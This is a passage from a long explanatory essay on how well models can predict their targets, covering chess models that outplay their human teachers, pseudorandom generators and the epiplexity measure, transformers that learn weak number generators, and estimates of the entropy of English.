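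*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program that uses the whole game so far and models how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia. This would be far larger than the gain from Maia to Maia-2, so it needs independent confirmation.

Tang and colleagues think the maximum accuracy for predicting moves is far below 100%, because even one player won't always make the same move in the same position. This maximum is hard to estimate because most positions in the middle of a game occur too rarely to tabulate the moves people play in them. Common openings and simple endings recur, but they may be more predictable than the rest of the game.

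Knowing who the player is should raise the maximum accuracy with which their moves can be predicted, as knowing the person does for coin flips and gambles. Tang and colleagues note that researchers have already adapted Maia to individual players and built a system that recognises players from their moves.

### Outplaying the people you learned from

A model can play better than the people it predicts, even though their randomness sets a floor on its prediction loss. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 20% choose each of three worse moves. A perfect model of these players has an average log loss of 1.92 bits, because it can't tell which move the next player will choose. But if it always plays the most common move, it plays this position perfectly.

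In another position, 45% of players fall into a trap, 35% find the best move and 20% play something else. A model that always plays the most common move will fall into the trap every time and do worse than the people it learned from.

Developers can gradually shift a model's outputs towards the most probable options by lowering its temperature. At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales them to add up to 1. The table shows how this affects the two positions.

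| Temperature | Finds the best move when mistakes are scattered | Finds the best move when there is a trap | Falls into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 34% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 26% | 71% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained models on online chess games by players below a certain rating. At a low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator has no such advantage on any single move, because its chance of finding the best move is the average of its teachers' chances. Zhang and colleagues found that low temperature helped a great deal in a small number of positions, as you would expect if it mostly prevents occasional blunders.

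A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. If the better players made fewer scattered mistakes, the model had fewer to average out.

Maia's results weakly suggest the same effect. The version trained on players rated around 1100 best predicted the moves of players rated around 1200, and the version trained on players rated around 1500 best predicted those of players rated around 1700. Maia always predicts the most common move, so its choices may resemble those of slightly stronger players, who make fewer random mistakes. But the pattern could also arise because stronger players play more good moves, which are easier to predict.

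A model can also beat its teachers by learning which of them to trust. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu et al., 2025) distinguishes cancelling random mistakes from two other ways to beat the teachers: picking the right expert for each subject, and combining knowledge that no single expert had combined. In the trap position, the most common move among strong players may well be the best one. A model that has learned how moves vary with players' ratings could find it by predicting what a very strong player would do. This wouldn't help in the unusual positions where stronger players blunder more often.

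### Where this leaves the teacher's ceiling

A model can therefore surpass its human teachers by averaging out their scattered mistakes, but it can't average out the mistakes they share. When people make the same mistake, more data from them only makes the model more confident that they will make it. The chess experiments show both the gain and its limits. A rating of 1500 is excellent for a model that has only seen weak players, but it is still very far below the best humans and even further below Stockfish.

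In writing, it is often unclear what counts as a mistake. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* treats the gap between the word a writer chose and the most likely word as noise. A commenter replied that the gap might sometimes be creativity, and another mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible. Always choosing the most likely word removes typos, but also most of what readers enjoy. The author conceded that less noise isn't always better, and recalled a venture-capital firm that refused to invest when all its partners were in favour.

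Forecasters may also not know enough. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, model each forecast as a signal about what will happen. The signal can be off in a consistent direction (bias), vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome (noise), or vary with things that do affect the outcome (information).

The difference matters when you average forecasts. Suppose half of a set of events each have an 80% chance of happening and the other half each have a 20% chance. The Brier scores below follow from the formula in the first section.

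| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Brier score of the average of many such forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true chances | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Is 10 points too high or too low at random | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Is always 10 points too high | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Says 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training people in probability, putting them in teams and selecting the most talented all improved accuracy, and reducing noise was an important part of each improvement. This suggests that a model could gain a good deal of accuracy by averaging ordinary forecasters. It would probably gain less by averaging superforecasters, who have already removed much of their noise.

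A model can combine the evidence behind people's forecasts instead of taking a plain average. Suppose two people start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who has seen both should say 84%.

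## Random targets and targets that are only hard to compute

Shteingart and Loewenstein couldn't tell whether the randomness left in people's coin flips comes from noisy neurons or from brain activity too complicated to follow. The same doubt arises whenever a predictor fails. The target may be random, it may follow a rule that would take far too much computation to work out, or it may have plenty of structure that the predictor hasn't learned yet. Extra capability keeps improving predictions only in the third case.

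### Three rules for a row of cells

An experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows how much a model's ability to predict can vary across three targets, even when none of them is random. The experiment uses rows of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one. They tried three rules, known as rules 15, 30 and 54.

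Each rule fits in a few lines of code, and a program that applied it 48 times would predict every cell with zero loss, but the models' results differed greatly between rules. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the starting row has only shifted sideways, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. On rule 30 they made no progress, as if the final row had come from coin flips. On rule 54 their loss kept falling slowly as they got more computation. That rule creates small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a model can improve by learning more of them.

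### Seeds and one-way functions

Cryptographers make targets like rule 30 on purpose. A one-way function is easy to compute, but a fast program given its output for a random input has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. Yudkowsky's lists of hashes and prime factors rely on functions that most experts believe are one-way. Rule 30 may also be one-way. When the researchers applied it only eight times, models learned to predict the final row as well as possible, but they never fully learned to recover the starting row from the final one.

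A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer output that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. JAX, a programming library for machine learning, does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the secret key. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that an output passes every fast test for randomness exactly when no fast program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. Even the best feasible predictor of such an output therefore can't do noticeably better than assigning 50% to every bit.

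Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. A predictor with unlimited computation could try every seed and discard those that don't match the output so far. After about 256 bits it would almost certainly have the right seed, and its loss on the rest would be zero. But there are about $1.2\times10^{77}$ possible seeds. A machine that had tested $10^{20}$ of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in $10^{39}$. A feasible predictor therefore has a loss of 1 bit per bit of output, or a million bits in total.

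Anyone who learned the 32-byte seed could predict the whole output on a laptop. Learning the seed would improve predictions more than any feasible increase in intelligence.

All of this assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, so secure generators exist if one-way functions do. The main evidence that one-way functions exist is that people have tried hard to break the best candidates and failed.

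### Splitting data into structure and noise

An entropy of 256 bits correctly describes the generator's output for a predictor with unlimited computation, but it doesn't show how well a real predictor, with limited computation, can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes two measures that account for the computing budget, both based on an older idea about compressing data.

Suppose you want to send a friend some data in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that gives a probability to every possible dataset, then use those probabilities to encode the one you have. An outcome with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode, so the length of the encoded data is the program's log loss. A longer, more elaborate program may make the encoded data shorter. Statisticians call this a two-part code, and one way to choose a model is to pick the one that gives the shortest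 total length.

The new measures add a time limit. Let $X$ be the data, and allow only programs that can calculate the probability of any dataset, and generate sample datasets, within $T$ steps. Among these programs, let $P^*$ be the one with the shortest expected total:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

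The length of the best program, $S_T(X)$, is the data's epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure worth writing into a program at this budget. The program's expected log loss, $H_T(X)$, is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is flipped a million times. A program that always gives heads a 50% chance has a loss of a million bits. A program that gives heads an 80% chance needs to be only slightly longer, and its loss is about 722,000 bits. No program has a lower expected loss, so the coin's epiplexity is tiny and nearly all the information is time-bounded entropy. The table gives approximate figures, in bits, for this coin and some other sources.

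| A million bits from | Loss with unlimited computation | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Almost none |
| A coin that lands heads 80% of the time | 722,000 | 722,000 | Almost none |
| Strict alternation, starting at random with 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | Almost none |
| A secure generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 | 1,000,000 | Almost none |

For the fair coin, no program can have an expected loss below a million bits, and a very short program that always predicts 50% already reaches that minimum. Any extra code would lengthen the first part of the message without shortening the second.

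The result for the secure generator takes more work. Let the generator $G$ stretch a random seed of $k$ bits, written $U_k$, to $n$ bits. Let $\varepsilon(k)$ be the largest advantage that any fast program has in telling the output from coin flips. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, which the formulas abbreviate to "poly". For some constant $c$, the researchers prove that

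$$n-2-n\,\varepsilon(k)\;<\;H_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k))\;\le\; n+c,\qquad S_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k))\;\le\; c+n\,\varepsilon(k).$$

For a secure generator, $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible, so the time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of the maximum, and the best program is hardly longer than one that always outputs 50%.

To see why, suppose a fast program had an expected loss well below $n$ bits. It would often have to give the generator's actual output a much higher probability than coin flips would. Probabilities add up to 1, so the program can give at most one string in $2^t$ a probability at least $2^t$ times its coin-flip probability. Coin flips would therefore rarely produce one of these high-probability strings, while the generator often would. Checking for such strings would be a fast way to tell the generator's output from coin flips, and a secure generator by definition allows no such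 test.

The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, and it assumes that secure generators exist. For a particular generator with a 256-bit seed, the million-bit figure also assumes that nobody has an attack far better than guessing.

An older measure, Kolmogorov complexity, gives a different answer. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string. The generator with the right seed written into it is a short, fast program that prints the million bits, so the output is simple by this measure, even with a time limit. Writing in one seed wouldn't help $P^*$, because it has to give good probabilities for the outputs of every possible seed.

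The theory can guarantee only a little structure in any data. If one-way functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. For a terabyte of data, the base-2 logarithm of the length in bits is only about 43. The researchers acknowledge that some natural data show much faster growth. The evidence that text contains a lot of learnable structure therefore comes from experiments.

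### Reading structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so the researchers estimated both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method needs only an ordinary training run. Let $Z_i$ be the tokens, $P_i$ the model just before it trains on $Z_i$, and $P_M$ the finished model. The estimate of epiplexity is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

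Each term is the loss on a token when it first appeared in training, minus the finished model's loss on the same token. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a model trains on a billion tokens and its loss averages 0.1 bits per token above the final value, the estimate is 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

The area is zero for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and small for strict alternation, because the loss falls almost at once. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling over a long stretch of training, as it did with rule 54.

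This method is a shortcut that doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length exists and runs within the time limit. The researchers also used a stricter method, in which a student model learns from samples generated by a series of teacher models. They added up the bits needed to convey those samples to the student, given its existing predictions, which produces an actual code for the student. The stricter method usually takes two to ten times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, but both methods ranked the datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

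The researchers applied the stricter method to web text, online chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Structure made up a tiny share of the information in all three. Text had the most structure, followed by chess and then images, although the images had the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, looked random.

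The researchers also used published formulas for how loss falls with model and dataset size to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens, with roughly the amount of compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. Text again had the highest estimated epiplexity and images the lowest. This fits developers' experience that training on text improves models at a much wider range of tasks than training on images does.

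Anything the model fails to learn counts as random in these figures, including patterns that a better training method would have found, so they don't measure how much randomness there is in the world. A larger budget usually moves some information from the random part to the structured part.

More computation can also reduce the amount of structure a model has to learn. In a second experiment with rule 54, the researchers compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the rows in between. At small compute budgets, direct prediction worked better, and those models learned more of the travelling patterns as their budget grew. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to run the rule. The rule is much shorter than a description of the patterns, so the estimated epiplexity fell sharply.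 A predictor with too little computation to run a simple rule may therefore have to learn more than one that can run it. The researchers expect this to be uncommon in natural data at realistic budgets.

A model can also learn more from a harder task. The researchers trained some models on chess games that listed the moves before the final position, and others on games that listed the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the models trained to do this ended with a higher loss, but their training data had higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they matched the other models at solving chess puzzles and were considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a predictor can gain abilities by inferring what the writer already knew, at least in chess.

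In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) applies these measures to financial markets and argues that prices are hard to predict because their causes are strategic and take a lot of computation to work out, even though price moves aren't literally random. Unlike rows of cells, markets have traders who act on the patterns they find, so a pattern stops being profitable once enough traders have the computing power to find it. The argument is purely theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how much structure remains for a better predictor to find.

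### Transformers that learned to crack weak generators

Many everyday pseudorandom generators were never meant to be secure, so they are a good test of what a model can work out from data that looks random. One of the simplest kinds, the linear congruential generator, computes each number from the previous one:

$$x_{t+1}=(a\,x_t+c)\bmod m.$$

A linear congruential generator multiplies the previous number by $a$, adds $c$, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the modulus $m$. With $a=5$, $c=3$ and $m=16$, a sequence starting at 7 continues with 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 3, 2, 1, 0, even though the sequence looks haphazard. When $m$ is a power of 2 and the generator visits every number before repeating, the last binary digit repeats every two numbers, the one before it every four, and so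 on.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to continue such sequences. They tested the models on values of $a$ and $c$ that had not appeared in training, so the models had to work out each sequence from its earlier numbers. With the modulus fixed at 2,048, a model needed only one layer with a single attention head (a component that draws on earlier input) to do this.

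That model had learned to use binary digits by itself, although it received each number as a separate symbol. Its accuracy jumped at every position that was a power of 2 (the 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on). To predict the next number, it relied mainly on the one that came before it by the largest power of 2 that the sequence allowed. It copied the digits that the two numbers had to share, and worked out the rest from other earlier numbers.

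Tao and colleagues found that models with only two layers could learn to predict generators with larger moduli, up to $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion), when trained on about a million combinations of $a$ and $c$. The number of earlier outputs a model needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required only about twice as many.

The task was harder when the modulus was also new to the model. Models then needed at least three layers, and training worked well when the number of different moduli in the training data was at least a quarter of the test modulus. For test moduli up to $2^{16}$, Tao and colleagues trained a six-layer model on 32,768 moduli with 128 values of $a$ for each.

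In a smaller four-layer model, one attention head estimated the modulus from the largest number so far, since every number in the sequence is below the modulus. When researchers replaced that head's output with its output for a sequence whose modulus was 1,024, the model often began predicting numbers below 1,024, although the real modulus was 2,048. Other heads grouped numbers by their remainders after division by small factors such as 3, 4 and 14. So the model had learned parts of a general method and wasn't just recalling sequences from training.

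Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied permuted congruential generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These generators apply the same rule to a hidden number, then shift, mix and rotate its binary digits and output only some of them. Models with up to about 50 million parameters learned to predict the output for moduli up to $2^{22}$. In a simpler test with a modulus of $2^{16}$, a model that saw only the top binary digit of each hidden number still predicted the 256th digit in the sequence with 95% accuracy.

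With scrambling, the models needed much more context. To be right 90% of the time, they needed about $\tfrac12\sqrt{m}$ numbers, which is 1,024 for the largest modulus tested. NumPy, a popular library for numerical computing, uses a generator of this family with a modulus of $2^{128}$. The same formula would require about $9\times10^{18}$ numbers, far more than any model can take as input. That is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that larger versions of these models wouldn't be able to predict NumPy's generator by the same method.

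Other methods can predict the NumPy generator. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers its hidden state from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attacker has to know the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling procedure, which the transformers had to learn. A specialised program, or a model that can write one, may therefore be able to predict a target that a trained model cannot.

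A flat loss curve is also weak evidence that a target is random. At a modulus of $2^{20}$, a model trained from scratch was still stuck after 75,000 steps, with 4% accuracy on the 640th number. A model that had first learned a smaller modulus avoided the long stall and became far more accurate in the same number of steps. Ordinary text contains easy and hard examples of many skills, which may help language models in the same way.

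None of these experiments involved secure generators, which Tao and Barkeshli leave for future work. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that a 17-layer transformer can run the Mersenne Twister, a widely used but insecure generator, if it can write out intermediate steps. But running a generator from a known state is much easier than working out the state from its output. They also report near-perfect accuracy at imitating the generator, measured on the training data itself. That data contained at most 4,096 examples, so the models may have memorised it.

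### How complicated a predictor has to be

The transformers needed extra layers or training for each harder family of generators. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short, elegant program can learn to predict every sequence. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

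The proof turns any predictor into a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every bit of this output wrong, yet the program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to $n$ bits must itself be at least about $n$ bits long.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. But his predictor runs all the programs of up to $n$ bits side by side, which would take far too long. Length and computing effort are therefore separate requirements. A predictor of people also doesn't need to handle sequences that somebody built to defeat it. The theorem still rules out a highest level of general predictive ability, because every predictor fails on some rule barely more complicated than itself.

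Legg's theorem is about sequences that follow a rule. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics and information theory, also covers random processes. It uses separate measures for how random a process is (its entropy rate) and how much information its best predictor must store (its statistical complexity). To find the statistical complexity, you group together all the pasts that lead to the same forecast of the future. The entropy of these groups is the average memory, in bits, that an ideal predictor needs.

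A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit and a statistical complexity of zero, because every past leads to the same forecast and the predictor needs no memory. A strictly alternating sequence has an entropy rate of zero and a complexity of 1 bit, because the predictor has to store the last symbol. If someone flips a fair coin but always writes heads after tails, the entropy rate is 0.67 bits and the statistical complexity is 0.92 bits. The most random of the three processes therefore needs the simplest predictor.

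Statistical complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, does not account for how much computation is needed. A generator that cycles through $2^{256}$ internal states has an entropy rate of zero and, if each state leads to a different future, a statistical complexity of 256 bits, which any phone can store. Working out the current state could be infeasible, but neither number measures that difficulty.

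### What more capability would gain

The table compares these targets with the coin flips that people make up and with ordinary text. Someone who can observe more, such as the seed or the person's history, may predict them better.

| Target | Lowest achievable log loss | What it takes to get there | Gain from more capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1 bit per flip | Saying 50% | None |
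| A stranger's made-up coin flips, given the previous seven | About 0.98 bits per flip | A table of frequencies | Almost none |
| Strict alternation | 0 | Noticing the pattern | None after that |
| Linear congruential generator, fixed modulus up to $2^{32}$ | 0, after enough numbers | A small transformer with varied training data | Large until the model learns the rule, then none |
| Secure generator, unknown 256-bit seed | 1 bit per bit with feasible computation; close to 0 with unlimited computation | Saying 50% for the first; trying up to $10^{77}$ seeds for the second | None, unless it is enough to break the generator |
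| Final row under rule 54, given the starting row | 0 | Running the rule step by step | Steady gains until the model can run the rule |
| Ordinary text | Unknown, but above 0 | Unknown | Continued gains, at a rising cost |

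## How much of written text remains unpredictable

Nobody knows the lowest log loss that a predictor of ordinary text could reach, but researchers have been estimating it since 1951. If today's models are already near that minimum, better models could predict text only slightly more accurately, whereas a large gap would mean that text contains a lot of structure that today's models don't capture.

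English written with 26 letters and a space would carry 4.75 bits per character if all 27 symbols were equally likely. Knowing how often each letter occurs lowers this to 4.03 bits, and knowing which letters tend to follow which lowers it to 3.32. To lower it further, Claude Shannon used people as predictors, because they also know words, grammar and clichés.

### Guessing and betting

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, guessing again until they were right. In one typical run, the participant got 79 of 102 characters on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight. In the main test, which used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the participant's first guess was right 80% of the time when given 100 letters of context.

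The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined giving them to the player's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. If the next number is 3, the twin's third guess is the right letter. The entropy of the list of numbers is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the passage.

The upper and lower bounds differ because the numbers of guesses don't show how sure the player was. Suppose a language has only two letters, and the first guess is right 80% of the time. The likelier letter might always have an 80% chance, which means 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60% of the letters might be certain and the other 40% coin flips, which means 0.40 bits. Shannon's formulas give these two values as the bounds. For the Jefferson biography with 100 letters known, the formulas give 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

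Those figures come from a hundred guesses about a single book. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney gets an upper bound of 1.24 bits from the raw counts, but 1.43 after smoothing them. The lower bound also assumes that people guess as well as possible. Liu gives the example of a player whose first guess is always wrong on a strictly alternating sequence of two letters. The sequence has no entropy, but Shannon's formula would give a lower bound of 2 bits per letter. Shannon thought that in practice other approximations more than made up for people's imperfect guesses.

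Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next character, which shows how confident they are. A player divides all their money among the 27 symbols, and the share on the correct one pays 27 to 1. If that share is $q$, the player's money grows by a factor of $27q$. Starting with one dollar and ending with $S_n$ dollars after $n$ characters, the player has an average log loss of

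$$\log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n .$$

A player with a loss of 1.3 bits per character would multiply their money about elevenfold with each character. The information theorist Kontoyiannis gives the results of this betting method as 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that the 1.25 came from the same text Shannon had used. Someone who understands English perfectly but bets badly will still lose money, so the method gives only an upper bound on the entropy of English.

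### Longer context

Shannon's players seemed to benefit from seeing up to 100 letters. But *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate in natural language* (Manin, 2006) describes two later experiments in which seeing more than 32 characters didn't help people. Language models can use far more context.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the log loss of four models at different points in long texts. With 100 characters of context, the losses on web pages were within Shannon's bounds. The losses were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, although different organisations had trained them. The fourth, which the researchers had trained themselves on much less data, did somewhat worse but showed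 the same pattern.

About half of the improvement came from tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty once they had seen enough of the text. The other half came from a general fall in uncertainty about the remaining tokens. During training, the fourth model quickly learned what it could from short contexts, but took much longer to learn to use distant text.

If the loss kept falling forever, the entropy per character of a long enough text would approach zero. Scheibner and colleagues consider this possible, although the loss falls much more slowly than older data on short contexts would suggest. The loss on poetry was higher than on web pages or Wikipedia, and it seemed to level off. They can't tell whether that is because poetry is less predictable or because the models had trained on less of it.

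A model's loss is always an upper bound on the entropy of text, because a better model might achieve a lower loss. Proving a lower bound is much harder. Liu gives the example of a string of digits that looks completely random but comes from far along in the decimal expansion of π, so a short program could predict it perfectly. Prose could likewise contain patterns that no current model captures.

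### The constant in scaling laws

Another way to estimate the minimum is to look at how the loss falls as models get larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained many models of different sizes from the same family, which became known as the Chinchilla study. They fitted a curve to the losses, with a constant for the level that the curve would approach given unlimited parameters and data. Liu writes the curve in terms of the computation $C$ used in training, counted in arithmetic operations:

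$$L(C)=1.69+\frac{1070}{C^{0.154}} .$$

The loss is measured in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. People often read the constant, 1.69, as the entropy of text. At 4.5 characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is about 0.54 bits per character, slightly below Shannon's lower bound.

But nobody has trained a model to a loss of 1.69 to see whether it stops improving there. The constant depends on the curve that researchers choose, and quite different constants can fit the same results. In the table below, the second column uses Liu's formula, and the third uses $1.50+189/C^{0.1124}$, a formula made up for comparison.

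| Computation | Loss if the curve levels off at 1.69 | Loss if it levels off at 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| $10^{30}$ | 1.72 | 1.58 |

Over a thousandfold range of computation, the two curves differ by about 0.01 nats, which imperfect training could easily hide. They differ much more in how far above the minimum they place models. For a model trained with about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, Liu's estimate for GPT-4, the gap is 0.14 nats on the first curve and 0.27 nats on the second. Liu notes that the Chinchilla study gave no error bars for its constant.

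The constant also depends on the data and the length of the context. A training loss averages over all the tokens in a passage, including those near the start, where the model has little context. If the loss is still falling at 10,000 characters, a model that reads longer passages should have a lower minimum. Converting to bits per character adds more uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues found that tokens average four to five characters, depending on the model and the text, so 1.69 nats per token could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.61 bits per character.

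| Method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | A biography of Jefferson | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King's betting game | The same book | At most 1.25 to 1.35 |
| Best compression program in early 2024, according to Liu | A billion bytes of English Wikipedia, including formatting code | At most 0.86 |
| Constant in the Chinchilla curve, converted by Liu | The study's training data | About 0.54 |

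These figures aren't strictly comparable, since Shannon's 27 symbols leave out capitals, digits and punctuation. But the newer methods generally show text to be more predictable than people's guesses suggested. There is no good evidence yet of where this trend will stop.

### People against models

In the original guessing game, people were the best predictors available. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a version in which 60 people guessed the next token of random web pages, seeing the answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player.

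Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%, partly because people aren't used to tokens, which can be fragments of words. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably but didn't disappear when the researchers counted only whole words. The models did equally well on text from their training data and on text held back from it, so they probably hadn't just memorised the pages.

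People can name the most likely next token, but they can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. So in a second game, 54 people saw the true next token beside one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and said how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability that people would have given the true token. By this estimate, people predicted worse than GPT-2 small. The estimate is much less reliable, because the researchers used only 120 tokens, assumed that everyone had the same probabilities, and used a method that penalised people who understood the text but were badly calibrated.

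The forum post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier version of the work, prompted a long argument about whether the contest was fair. One commenter pointed out that when AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, it faced people who had trained for years. Another thought that the brain might predict language very well in circuits that a player can't consult, which would make the test like attaching GPT-3 to a robot and having it play through a camera and a mouse. Others answered that the claim was only about how well people do at the game, so abilities they can't use in it don't count.

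After peer review, Roger wrote that the original results were slightly overstated, largely because people struggle with tokens and fine-grained probabilities. He was still confident that even the smallest models in practical use far outperform people at this task.

### Why better prediction didn't make better writers

GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, but it couldn't write a coherent article. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to give a probability to every plausible one. Much of the predictor's capacity therefore goes to habits of wording that readers barely notice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that better prediction doesn't show that they can plan.

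Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the forum post, argued that next-token scores barely reflect whether a long text makes sense. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing something absurd in each sentence, while a person never would. When the model predicts human text, that 1% worsens its score by only 0.014 bits per sentence. But if it writes a 100-sentence story, it has a 63% chance of including at least one absurdity.

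Improvement on tokens that require reasoning can be just as hard to see in the average. Suppose one token in a thousand is like the killer's name in Sutskever's murder mystery. A model that learns to solve the crimes might raise its probability for the right name from 10% to 90%. That saves 3.2 bits on the name, but only 0.003 bits per token when averaged over the whole text. In Liu's formula, going from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ operations saves about 60 times as much per token.

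A model could gain an important ability while its average loss barely changed, and a model can reach a superhuman loss mostly by predicting which of two synonyms a writer prefers. So even if we knew how close a model's loss was to the entropy of text, we would know little about how much ability it could still gain by learning to predict text better.

### Where the remaining bits are

Shannon's players made most of their mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the most continuations are possible. Few remain after a string like "eleph". Manin cites a later computer analysis in which the first letter of a word carried about 4 bits of information and the fifth only 0.6 to 0.7.

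Manin also ran an online game in Russian in which over 8,000 people made almost 900,000 guesses and judgments about words in literary texts. The chance of guessing a missing word fell steadily as the word got longer, even in prose, where players had no clue to its length. Manin suggests that languages evolve to spread information evenly, so that longer words carry more of it.

Some of the remaining loss comes from choices that hardly affect the meaning. One person who tried the token-guessing game listed near misses such as "deserved" for "earned" and "drive" for "dedication". If, given the earlier text, a writer is equally likely to use either of two words, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit on that choice.

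Names, numbers and changes of topic can take many more bits to encode. A surname chosen from 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about 10 bits when it first appears, but often close to none after that. This may be one reason why Scheibner and colleagues found more near-certain tokens in longer contexts. The date of a battle takes almost no bits if the predictor has already learned it.

### Memorising noise

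A model can lower its training loss on random text by memorising it. If it sees the same page of random digits often enough, its loss on that page can fall from 3.32 bits per digit to nearly zero, but its loss on a new page of random digits will still be 3.32 bits per digit. Memorising a million digits also takes about 3.3 million bits of storage, which the model could have used for something else. The junk biographies described earlier show how much this can reduce the useful knowledge a model stores.

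Another reason not to estimate the entropy of text from training loss is that a model that has memorised its training data can have a loss on that data below the entropy of the source. Only its loss on new text measures how well it predicts.

A developer might try to save capacity by skipping tokens that can't be learned. High loss alone doesn't identify these tokens, but comparing two models helps. If a stronger model predicts a token much better than the one in training, the weaker model has something to learn from it. If both do equally badly, the token may be noise, or predicting it may require an ability that neither model has. This test can't distinguish dice rolls from the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but skipping both would be sensible.

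### Asking a model to flip a coin

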